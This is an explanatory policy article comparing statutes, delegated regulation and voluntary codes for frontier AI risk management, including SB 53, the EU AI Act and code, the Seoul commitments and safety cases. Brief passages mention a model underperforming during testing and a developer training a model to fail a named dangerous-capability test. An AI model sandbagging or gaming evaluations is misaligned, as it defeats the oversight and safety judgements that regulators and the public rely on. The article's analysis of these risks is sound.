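# Statutes, delegated regulation and voluntary codes for AI company risk management

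## What is to be required of AI companies, and by which legal instruments?

Risk management at an AI company means identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring the harms that its models could cause, with named people responsible for each task. Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have tried to shape how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do this. A government can write companies' duties into a statute, empower a regulator to write them, or rely on voluntary codes, and many governments combine these approaches. California enacted a statute in September 2025. The European Union (EU) supplemented its AI Act, a binding 2024 law, with a voluntary code in July 2025. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, which are promises from sixteen companies.

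These texts ask developers for much the same conduct. They differ more in what happens to a developer that does not comply.

### What risk management consists of

The cycle starts with a safety framework, a written policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists four risks that every framework has to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describes the precautions each tier would require. The framework is written early so that the developer chooses its precautions before it has a finished product to sell.

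Risk assessment estimates how much risk a given model poses. Developers run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. These include sets of questions, red-teaming (testers try to make the model misbehave) and uplift studies (researchers measure how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task). Developers then work out how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. Tests can understate a model's abilities if testers prompt it badly or the model underperforms during testing, so the EU code also calls for a safety margin.

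If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it and assess the model again. Mitigations include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. Security is a separate task that mainly protects the model weights, the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

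Two further parts involve people outside the company. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell an authority when something goes wrong. In outside review, independent experts test the model or check whether the developer follows its own framework.

### Where existing laws and codes agree

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Six are state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and some of them are now law. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a legislative proposal from the developer Anthropic.

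Caroli and Mehta found four elements in all nine: a safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), a risk assessment, and mitigation. All but Anthropic's proposal also contain security measures, an omission Caroli and Mehta found surprising. Most of the legislation requires incident reports, but the deadlines vary. The state bills usually allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU code's deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

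The laws and the EU code differ on outside review. California's legislators added a mandatory outside evaluator to their bill in July 2025 but later removed it. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their first draft, and both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement. The EU code also includes it, but exempts developers whose model is no riskier than an existing safe one, or who searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Industry objected that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

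Two other provisions were dropped during the drafting of state laws: a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and a ban on releasing a model whose risk is too high. Under the EU code and the Seoul commitments, developers do promise not to proceed if the risk is too high, but they make that judgement themselves. There is broad agreement that developers should describe and disclose what they do, but little agreement that anyone else should judge or stop a model.

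The texts also differ in whom and what they cover. California's law applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and can also designate smaller models individually. Its list of risks is longer than California's.

The agreement should count for less than nine separate endorsements would. Caroli and Mehta trace it to the same experts, companies and civil society groups taking part in one process after another. Bengio, for instance, campaigned for SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, before he worked on the EU code. They also observe that state bills lose their most disputed clauses on the way to passage, and they call what remains a minimum common denominator. The overlap is good evidence of what legislators and developers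 will accept, but weak evidence that these measures prevent harm.

### The instruments, in order of legal force

A legislature writes a statute, and only the legislature can change it. A company that breaks the statute faces the penalty it sets. California's SB 53 is one example, and its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), though CSIS puts the start a year later, which seems to be a mistake. Every year the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether the law's definition of a frontier model needs updating, but the department cannot update it.

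Delegated regulation removes that wait. A statute grants a minister, agency or commission the power to write binding rules within stated limits, and the same body can later amend them, normally after consulting the public. The statute sets the consequences for breaking these rules, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the power granted. SB 53 contains a small power of this kind. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal one. A developer that does so but fails to meet the federal standard violates the state law.

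Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty, and a code or technical standard, often drafted with industry, describes one accepted way to meet it. Independent experts prepared the EU code, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) records, and the Commission's AI Office published it. Drafters can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law, but a revision is of little use to companies until the regulator accepts it. A company that departs from the code does not commit an offence by doing so, but it has to show that it met the duty in some other way.

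Codes and standards differ in how strongly following them counts as evidence of compliance with the law. The strongest effect is a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat anyone who follows a recognised standard as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. EU law gives this effect to harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The general-purpose AI code has a weaker effect, and its opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

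No statute requires companies to follow a voluntary code. Companies write the code, alone or with a government or trade body, and each company decides whether to join and whether to stay. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, so long as they explain the change publicly, and it contains no sanctions. A company that breaks its commitments risks criticism and perhaps lost business, but it risks legal trouble only if some other law applies, such as a ban on misleading statements.

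The word "regulation" refers to laws of different rank in the United States and the European Union. *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a guide from members of NAIAC, a US federal advisory committee, explains that in the United States Congress passes legislation and agencies issue regulations under authority from Congress. An EU Regulation is a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopt, so it corresponds to an American statute.

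| Instrument | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Act of Congress or of a state legislature | Act of Parliament, or "primary legislation" | Regulation or Directive |
| Delegated regulation | Agency regulation or rule | Statutory instrument, or "secondary legislation" | Delegated or implementing act of the Commission |
| Co-regulatory code or standard | Industry standard that a statute or agency recognises | Approved code of practice | Harmonised standard; code of practice under the AI Act |
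| Voluntary code | Voluntary commitments; frameworks of the standards institute NIST | Voluntary code | Voluntary code or pledge |

### How binding, and how specific?

How binding a requirement is and how specific it is are separate choices, so an instrument's place in that ranking does not determine how detailed its requirements are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes specificity as a spectrum from principles to rules. A principle states an aim and leaves the means to the company, for example that AI systems should be safe and secure. A rule prescribes the conduct, for example that developers must follow a particular protocol to evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities. Either could appear in an Act of Parliament or in a company's blog post.

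The EU's binding rules for AI developers are much less specific than its voluntary code. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The next point, reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires them to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. Neither provision sets out the practical steps, but the code does. It calls for encryption of at least 256-bit strength for unreleased model weights and a review at least every six months of who can access them. The developer's report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The code also suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work.

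Some of that detail is flexible, since developers may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. Other instruments are both binding and precise, or neither. SB 53 is binding and sets exact deadlines for incident reports of 15 days, or 24 hours where someone's life is at risk. The Seoul commitments are voluntary and loose, and each signatory sets its own threshold for when a risk becomes intolerable.

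Some statutory duties are more binding than others. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that ignores these duties breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### One duty at four levels

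Consider the duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The four sample sentences below are illustrations, not quotations from any law.

A legislature might write: *A frontier developer shall evaluate each model for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm before making it available to others.* A developer that skipped the tests would break the law even if nobody came to harm, and a public authority could take it to court. SB 53 achieves a similar result indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it assesses dangerous capabilities, comply with that framework, and publish a summary of its assessments no later than release. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A developer is therefore liable if it omits a test its framework promised, but a developer whose framework promises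 very little has few such commitments to break.

A regulator might use a power in that statute to add this rule: *The developer shall run the biological and cyber tests in Schedule 1 and send the results to the Agency 20 business days before release.* The developer then knows which tests to run, and the Agency can replace Schedule 1 when newer models make it outdated. A developer that omits a listed test is in breach, even if it ran another test that it thought was better. Depending on the statute, the Agency may be able to fine the developer or block the release without first going to court.

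In a co-regulatory code, a testing requirement could read: *Signatories will run state-of-the-art evaluations, normally allow evaluators at least 20 business days, and engage qualified outside evaluators.* This is close to the commitments in the EU code. A developer can decline to sign and demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It must still comply with Article 55, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

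A voluntary code might contain only the sentence "We will assess our models for severe risks before we deploy them." A company that ignores this commitment pays no fine, and outsiders may not notice unless the company has published enough for them to check.

### Is a legal duty needed at all?

The classic argument for regulation is that harm from AI would fall on outsiders. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most victims will be neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A company that counts only its own likely losses will spend less on prevention than the public would want. Economists call this an externality, a form of market failure, and NAIAC's guide treats market failures as the conventional ground for regulation.

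Competition makes this worse, because careful testing takes weeks and a developer that waits can lose customers to one that does not. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Caroli and Mehta point out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. A common legal duty would reduce the cautious developer's disadvantage, but only against rivals covered by the same law.

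Only the company knows its test results, its near misses and how it uses unreleased models internally. In SB 53, California's legislature declared that publishing a safety framework was already industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Dangerous properties may well emerge during training, when no outsider has access to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are.

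The opposing case begins with existing law. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a developer whose carelessness injures people can in principle be sued for damages. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 might only have codified obligations that developers already had. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to take care without requiring officials to define what care consists of. Markets also encourage care, since business customers avoid unreliable products and insurers charge more for bad risks, and Anthropic held Mythos back without being forced to. New duties also have drawbacks. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that too broad a law would divert scarce regulators from the most dangerous systems.

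Liability has weaknesses where harms are extreme. Compensation comes only after the harm, and injured people have to prove carelessness and causation, often from records the developer holds. A court also can't collect more than the company can pay. One of SB 53's criteria for a catastrophe is property damage above $1 billion, which is twice the annual revenue of a developer at the law's $500 million threshold. The richest developers could pay far more, but not for every disaster the law is meant to address. Market discipline also fails, because customers and insurers can respond only to risks they know about. Someone who trusts courts and markets more than regulators therefore still has a reason to support mandatory disclosure and incident reporting, but a much weaker reason to support a law that prescribes which safety tests developers must run.

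## How detailed should a requirement be, and who should write it?

Legislators who impose a duty have to decide how detailed to make it, from a broad principle to a specific rule. They also have to decide who will fill in what they leave open, such as a regulator, a standards body or the developers. Lawyers and economists studied both choices long before anyone proposed to regulate AI.

### When should a pilot retire?

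*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) uses airline pilots to show why no wording is best in every respect. Suppose a policymaker wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver drafts three versions of the rule. The first bars anyone past their sixtieth birthday, as the US rule then did. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses tables to disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

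He judges them by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" comes close to the policymaker's aim, but two examiners may read it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but applying them would take a lot of work. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because an exemption for "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds is vague, and one for those who can run five miles in 40 minutes is precise but has little to do with flying.

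AI law has versions of all three. A compute threshold such as California's resembles the birthday rule, because a developer can count operations but the count is only loosely related to danger. A duty to keep risk acceptable has the same strengths and weaknesses as the "unreasonable risk" standard. A schedule of named tests, with a pass mark for every dangerous capability, would resemble the tables.

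The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, favoured precise rules in general. Diver, whose article grew out of a report for ACUS, concluded that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. He weighs precision's effects on how many people comply, how often the rule covers cases it shouldn't or misses cases it should cover, and how much the rule costs to write and apply. Clear wording matters most for offences that are easy to conceal and for agencies with heavy caseloads. Flexible or intricate wording is better where misclassifying a case does great damage. Licensing standards tend to be less precise than prohibitions because officials must predict how something large and complicated will turn out.

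Decisions to release frontier models look like licensing cases because they are few, their stakes are high and their effects are uncertain. These features favour a principle over an exact rule. Failing to report an incident is easy to conceal, which favours an exact duty with a deadline, like the one in California's SB 53. Diver also expects legislatures to prefer open wording because many members with different values have to agree on it. A vague clause in an AI statute may therefore reflect a political compromise rather than a judgement that the science is unsettled.

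The wording also affects how companies behave. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance whether they are within the limit, and the police can check with a camera. But companies can treat a specific rule as a box to tick, or meet its wording while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on one named test of dangerous capabilities without making it safer.

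A principle is harder to game than a detailed rule and gives companies a reason to look for better methods. Schuett and colleagues, citing Julia Black's 2008 article *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation*, give the example of UK financial services law, which requires firms to show that fair treatment of customers is at the heart of their business model. But a firm under such a duty can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator, so cautious firms may do too much and bold ones too little. Officials who decide case by case may also be inconsistent or biased. When something goes wrong, responsibility is harder to assign because the company chose the method and the regulator accepted it.

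### Writing once, applying many times

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of cost. (His "standards" are principles such as "drive at a reasonable speed", not technical standards.) Somebody has to work out what careful conduct consists of. Under a rule, the authority does this once, in advance. Under a principle, each company does it when deciding how to act, and a regulator or court does it again when judging what the company did. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

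*total cost = cost of writing the requirement + (number of applications × cost of each application)*

Rules usually cost more to write than principles but less to apply, so the case for a rule gets stronger as the number of applications rises. In an invented example, a principle costs $1 million to write and $2 million each time someone applies it, while a rule costs $10 million to write and $0.5 million each time. Each decision to release a model counts as one application.

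| Invented case, over one year | Principle | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 release decisions | 7 | 11.5 |
| 6 release decisions | 13 | 13 |
| 28 release decisions | 57 | 24 |
| 28 decisions, four versions of the rule | 57 | 54 |
| 28 decisions, five versions of the rule | 57 | 64 |
| 28 decisions, poor fit costing 1.18 each | 57 | about 57 |

With 28 decisions, the rule saves 33. That saving disappears only if the authority has to write the rule more than about 4.3 times in the year, counting the first version, or if the rule's poor fit costs more than about 1.18 per decision. Few regulators could issue five versions of a rule in a year, so on ordinary cost assumptions the rule is clearly cheaper.

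Poor fit is the greater threat to the saving from using a rule instead of a principle. If a badly chosen rule raised the chance of a billion-dollar loss by one in 850 per release, compared with the principle, the expected damage would cancel the saving. Testing is unlikely to detect a difference that small, given that Schuett and colleagues describe the testing of frontier models as "more art than science". But a principle can also be applied badly, since companies and officials may misread it. Diver describes the move to clearer wording as exchanging errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification, and the $1.18 million in the example is the difference between the expected damage from each.

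The formula also adds up costs that different parties pay. The regulator pays to write a rule, while companies bear much of the cost of interpreting a principle. A regulator with a small budget may therefore choose a principle even when a rule would cost society less. The regulator still pays some of the cost of interpretation later, when it has to judge each company's reading of the principle.

Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to act on a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than on a principle whose meaning is settled only after they have acted. If a regulator explains "acceptable risk" only after a developer has released a model, the explanation can't inform the decision to release it.

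Kaplow (2012) stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a rule is and when that detail is decided are separate matters. The pilots' age limit is simple and fixed in advance, whereas a court could write fifty pages applying "unreasonable risk" to a single pilot. A legislature that adopts a principle therefore leaves the detail for somebody else to supply later, rather than making the law simpler. This delay is tolerable if early mistakes are small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

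### Eight questions for each requirement

Schuett and colleagues turn these considerations into a procedure for policymakers. They distinguish three levels: legislation, delegated regulation, and voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level normally adds detail to the one above it. A rule-based approach keeps the statute fairly abstract but makes the regulation and standards exact, while a principle-based approach leaves even the standards quite open.

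The procedure applies to one requirement at a time, because a single law may need both an exact reporting deadline and a broadly worded duty of safety. Four questions determine how detailed a requirement can be, and another four determine who should supply the detail.

| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| **How specific should the requirement be at most?** | |
| How well do experts understand the risks? | Exact rules suit risks whose causes experts understand and expect to remain stable. |
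| Is it clear which conduct reduces the risks? | Established good practice supports a rule; disagreement supports a principle. |
| How important is legal certainty? | Greater need for certainty usually favours detail, though companies may struggle with a long technical list. |
| Do companies' incentives match the regulatory aim? | If so, companies can have latitude. If not, they need tighter wording or closer oversight. |
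| **Who should specify it?** | |
| Who has expertise and information? | Whoever has them, or can acquire them, should write the detail. |
| How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? | Frequent change favours the body that can amend fastest. Legislatures are usually slowest, but standards bodies that work by consensus can be slow too. |
| Do the possible authors' incentives match the aim? | A standards body dominated by industry may neglect outsiders, while a regulator concerned only with accidents may neglect innovation. |
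| Can higher bodies oversee lower ones? | Delegation is safer if the higher body can supervise the work or take it back. |

The first four questions give an upper limit on how detailed a rule should be, not a level to aim for. A rule more detailed than that is likely to impose needless work or miss its aim. The questions have no weights, however, so two officials who agree on every answer could still set the limit in different places. Schuett and colleagues call their framework coarse and say they are very unsure about the exact positions they assign.

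### Capability scaling policies and model reporting

They tested the framework on nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023. One is the responsible capability scaling policy, a safety framework that also commits the developer to pausing if it cannot take the promised precautions.

The answers to the first four questions mostly support an abstract duty. Many of the risks are poorly understood, attempts to define capability thresholds are recent, good practice for dangerous-capability tests does not yet exist, and experts disagree about which precautions suit which capability. Developers' incentives, however, support a more specific rule, because a company that profits from releasing a model has reason to set its thresholds high.

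No public body is well placed to write AI companies' risk management policies. The companies have most of the expertise, as well as private data on what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The policies may also need to change faster than legislatures, regulators or standards bodies can revise them. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend requiring developers to have a policy, describing its purpose and main parts in law, and having regulators oversee what the companies write. They think legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments.

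Firmer rules suit reporting to governments and the public. The kinds of information a government needs are fairly clear, and many developers already publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its tests. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, such as to protect intellectual property, so a loosely worded duty would encourage them to report little. Regulators routinely collect information from companies, so they can write the list of required information themselves rather than leave it to a standards body, where industry may have more influence. They would still benefit from asking companies and civil society what to include.

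Security falls between the two. The best protection depends on details of each company's systems, and some attacks specific to AI are still poorly understood. But national security agencies know a great deal about thieves and spies, some of it classified, and can help regulators write fairly exact requirements.

SB 53 and the EU code roughly follow this pattern. Both set exact deadlines for reporting incidents but leave much of the safety framework's substance to the developer. The code also gives figures for security and for evaluators' time. Schuett and colleagues had warned against too much detail even in voluntary standards. The code's drafters evidently thought that evaluators' working conditions could already be specified in numbers, even if the tests themselves could not.

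### Three recommendations and seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues use the nine practices to derive three recommendations for the early years of regulation. The first is that the law should require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and set exact rules where the knowledge to write them already exists.

The second is close oversight. Regulators would need powers to demand information, investigate, and fix practices that violate the principles, and some might station staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would also test models and audit whether companies had followed their own policies.

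Third, governments should urgently build regulators' capacity to judge a company's safety arguments without outside help. As good practice emerges and regulators gain experience, more of the requirements should become rules.

US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from exact rules toward principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after experience, including the accident at Three Mile Island, had shown that the rules were burdensome and did not prevent major accidents. Schuett and colleagues attribute the different starting point to the technology's military origin, which meant that regulators at first knew more than industry did. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that rules automatically improve with time.

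The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, lettered A to G, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong. Events since they wrote in 2024 bear on some of these assumptions, and for others it is possible to say what evidence would settle them.

Assumption A is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. Evidence against it would include experts agreeing on how a given harm happens, or pre-release tests that correctly predicted later incidents. Lawmakers had not settled on one list of risks by 2025, when the EU code covered more risks than California's law.

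B holds that many safety practices are immature. A good test of maturity would be whether two competent teams, evaluating the same model separately, reach the same conclusion. The figures in the EU code suggest that practice is more settled in security and reporting than in judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. If so, B's argument supports principles for that judgement but not for everything a developer does.

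Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, according to C. They employ many of the leading researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models, and invented some widely used techniques, such as training models on human feedback. One could check whether this still holds by tracing where the new safety methods of 2025 and 2026 came from, and by asking whether outside researchers with equal access found problems that developers had missed. Even a company that is able to innovate may not do so when the results would delay a product.

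D is the claim that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The relevant evidence is how companies act when caution costs them money. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos counts against a simple version of the claim, while the uneven reporting that California's legislature found supports it. Schuett and colleagues concede that D does not clearly favour principles over rules. Companies with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle in their own favour, but they may also game a rule.

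Regulators have limited expertise and access to information (E). These limits need to be assessed separately, expertise by looking at staffing and technical hires, and access by looking at regulators' legal powers and how they use them. California's incident reports and the European Commission's power to demand access to models have started to improve access to information. However, regulators can make little use of that access without staff who know what to look for.

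The argument depends most on F, the claim that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging significantly easier, and regulators can ask independent experts for help. The best evidence would be a record of how many safety frameworks a regulator has reviewed, what faults it found, and whether outside experts later agreed. The Commission's enforcement powers are too recent to have produced much of this evidence. If F is false, principles enforced by weak regulators could be worse than imperfect rules, because with rules an inexperienced official at least knows what to check.

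Assumption G is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. It could be tested by looking at compliance spending, releases delayed by unclear law, and the size of the companies each law covers. SB 53 is consistent with this assumption because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with high revenue. The EU's compute threshold does not depend on revenue, so it could cover a developer with a much smaller legal budget.

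### Regulating the plan

Management-based regulation, the subject of a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, governs how a company plans. It falls between a rule about conduct and a principle about results. The law requires a company to identify its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and follow the plan, but doesn't dictate the plan's content. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat this as another name for principle-based regulation, while others see a real difference.

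Under a pure principle, an inspector has to decide whether the company's risk is acceptable. Under management-based regulation, the inspector can first check whether a plan exists, whether it covers the required topics, and whether staff followed it. These are close to yes-or-no questions, so the law can specify the process exactly and leave the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own technology.

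SB 53 works largely in this way, as does the part of the EU code that requires a safety framework. The approach suits a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work, and it produces written plans that the regulator can compare and later use to draft firmer rules. Its weakness is that a company can faithfully follow a poor plan. Field studies in industries that have used such plans for longer can test whether they reduce harm.

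### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case goes further, because the company has to defend its plan as well as follow it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and the person or body responsible then decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

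Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Before then, companies showed that their products were safe by following design rules, and critics argued that this did not make them examine the whole system. Nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles now all use safety cases.

Each safety case has four components. The objectives define "safe enough". In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments explain why the system meets that objective. For present models, the usual argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside red-teamers, expert consultations and forecasts. The scope sets out the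 conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the model and with which safeguards. It might allow for one year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer would need a new case.

A safety framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. A developer could use a safety case to show that a new model stays below every threshold in its framework. The developer would also have to explain why those thresholds are right and why a model below them is safe enough to release. A law that requires only that a company keep its own commitments does not require this explanation.

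It is uncertain how much protection this gives. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics argue that a good case is very hard to write or review, and that a bad one creates false confidence. If they are right, assumption F also has a serious problem. The inability argument would no longer work for models with much more dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

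### Do companies then set their own targets?

Critics can object that principles, plans and safety cases all let companies decide how much danger the public should accept. A developer can set itself a lenient target and fully comply with it.

One answer is that a legislature or regulator could set the acceptable level of risk, and the developer could choose how to stay below it and make the case that it has done so. If a regulator set the one-in-ten-million figure, it would be a public decision rather than the company's own target. The law can also list the risks that every plan must cover, so that a company cannot leave out an awkward one.

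That answer only partly works. A developer cannot directly observe a yearly risk of one in ten million, so it has to estimate the risk from tests and assumptions about misuse. It can choose optimistic assumptions even when it cannot choose the target. Public targets therefore need a reviewer who understands the developer's argument well enough to challenge it and has the power to reject it.

Schuett and colleagues make their second and third recommendations largely for this reason. A government that adopts only the first, requiring principles without close oversight or capable regulators, gets nearly the arrangement that critics describe. SB 53 is open to the objection because the state has no general power to reject a framework as too weak. The AI Act is less open to it because the duty to mitigate systemic risk does not depend on the developer's promises. The Commission can therefore, in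 principle, find that a developer followed its own framework and still broke the law.

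## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

A developer that follows a voluntary code sets its own targets and decides whether it has met them. Since 2023 AI companies have made five main sets of promises about severe risks, and researchers have checked some of them against public documents. The record is mixed. The largest developers can show that they did most of what they promised the White House, but eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework by late 2025.

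### Five sets of promises

| Promise | What companies agree to do | If a company doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what models can and cannot do, and support research on social harms and benefits | No penalty, and nobody monitors compliance |
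| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | No penalty |
| Company safety frameworks (from 2023) | Whatever the company writes | The company can revise the framework, though some statutes now penalise breaches |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities | No penalty; developers can decline to take part |
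| White House Accord (September 2026) | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts sixteen companies that made the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues.

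Sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments, and the number later grew to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reprints the strongest commitment, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access to those models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that this early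 access lasts about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that officials can build on the work of CAISI, a federal centre that already tests models before release under voluntary agreements.

Companies may find it hard to refuse government review of their AI models under President Trump's executive order. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warns clients that taking part may become an industry norm. But outsiders cannot tell whether companies are complying. The government had still not published the framework for these reviews on 9 September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged the president to release it.

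President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could supply the independent evidence that earlier promises lacked, depending on who chooses the auditor and what they may publish.

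### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

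The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only 17% is possible because no company scored above two-thirds. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies make no models that generate either and received the points automatically.

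A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Some promises were too vague to score strictly. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

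The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by late 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories and the French developer Mistral.

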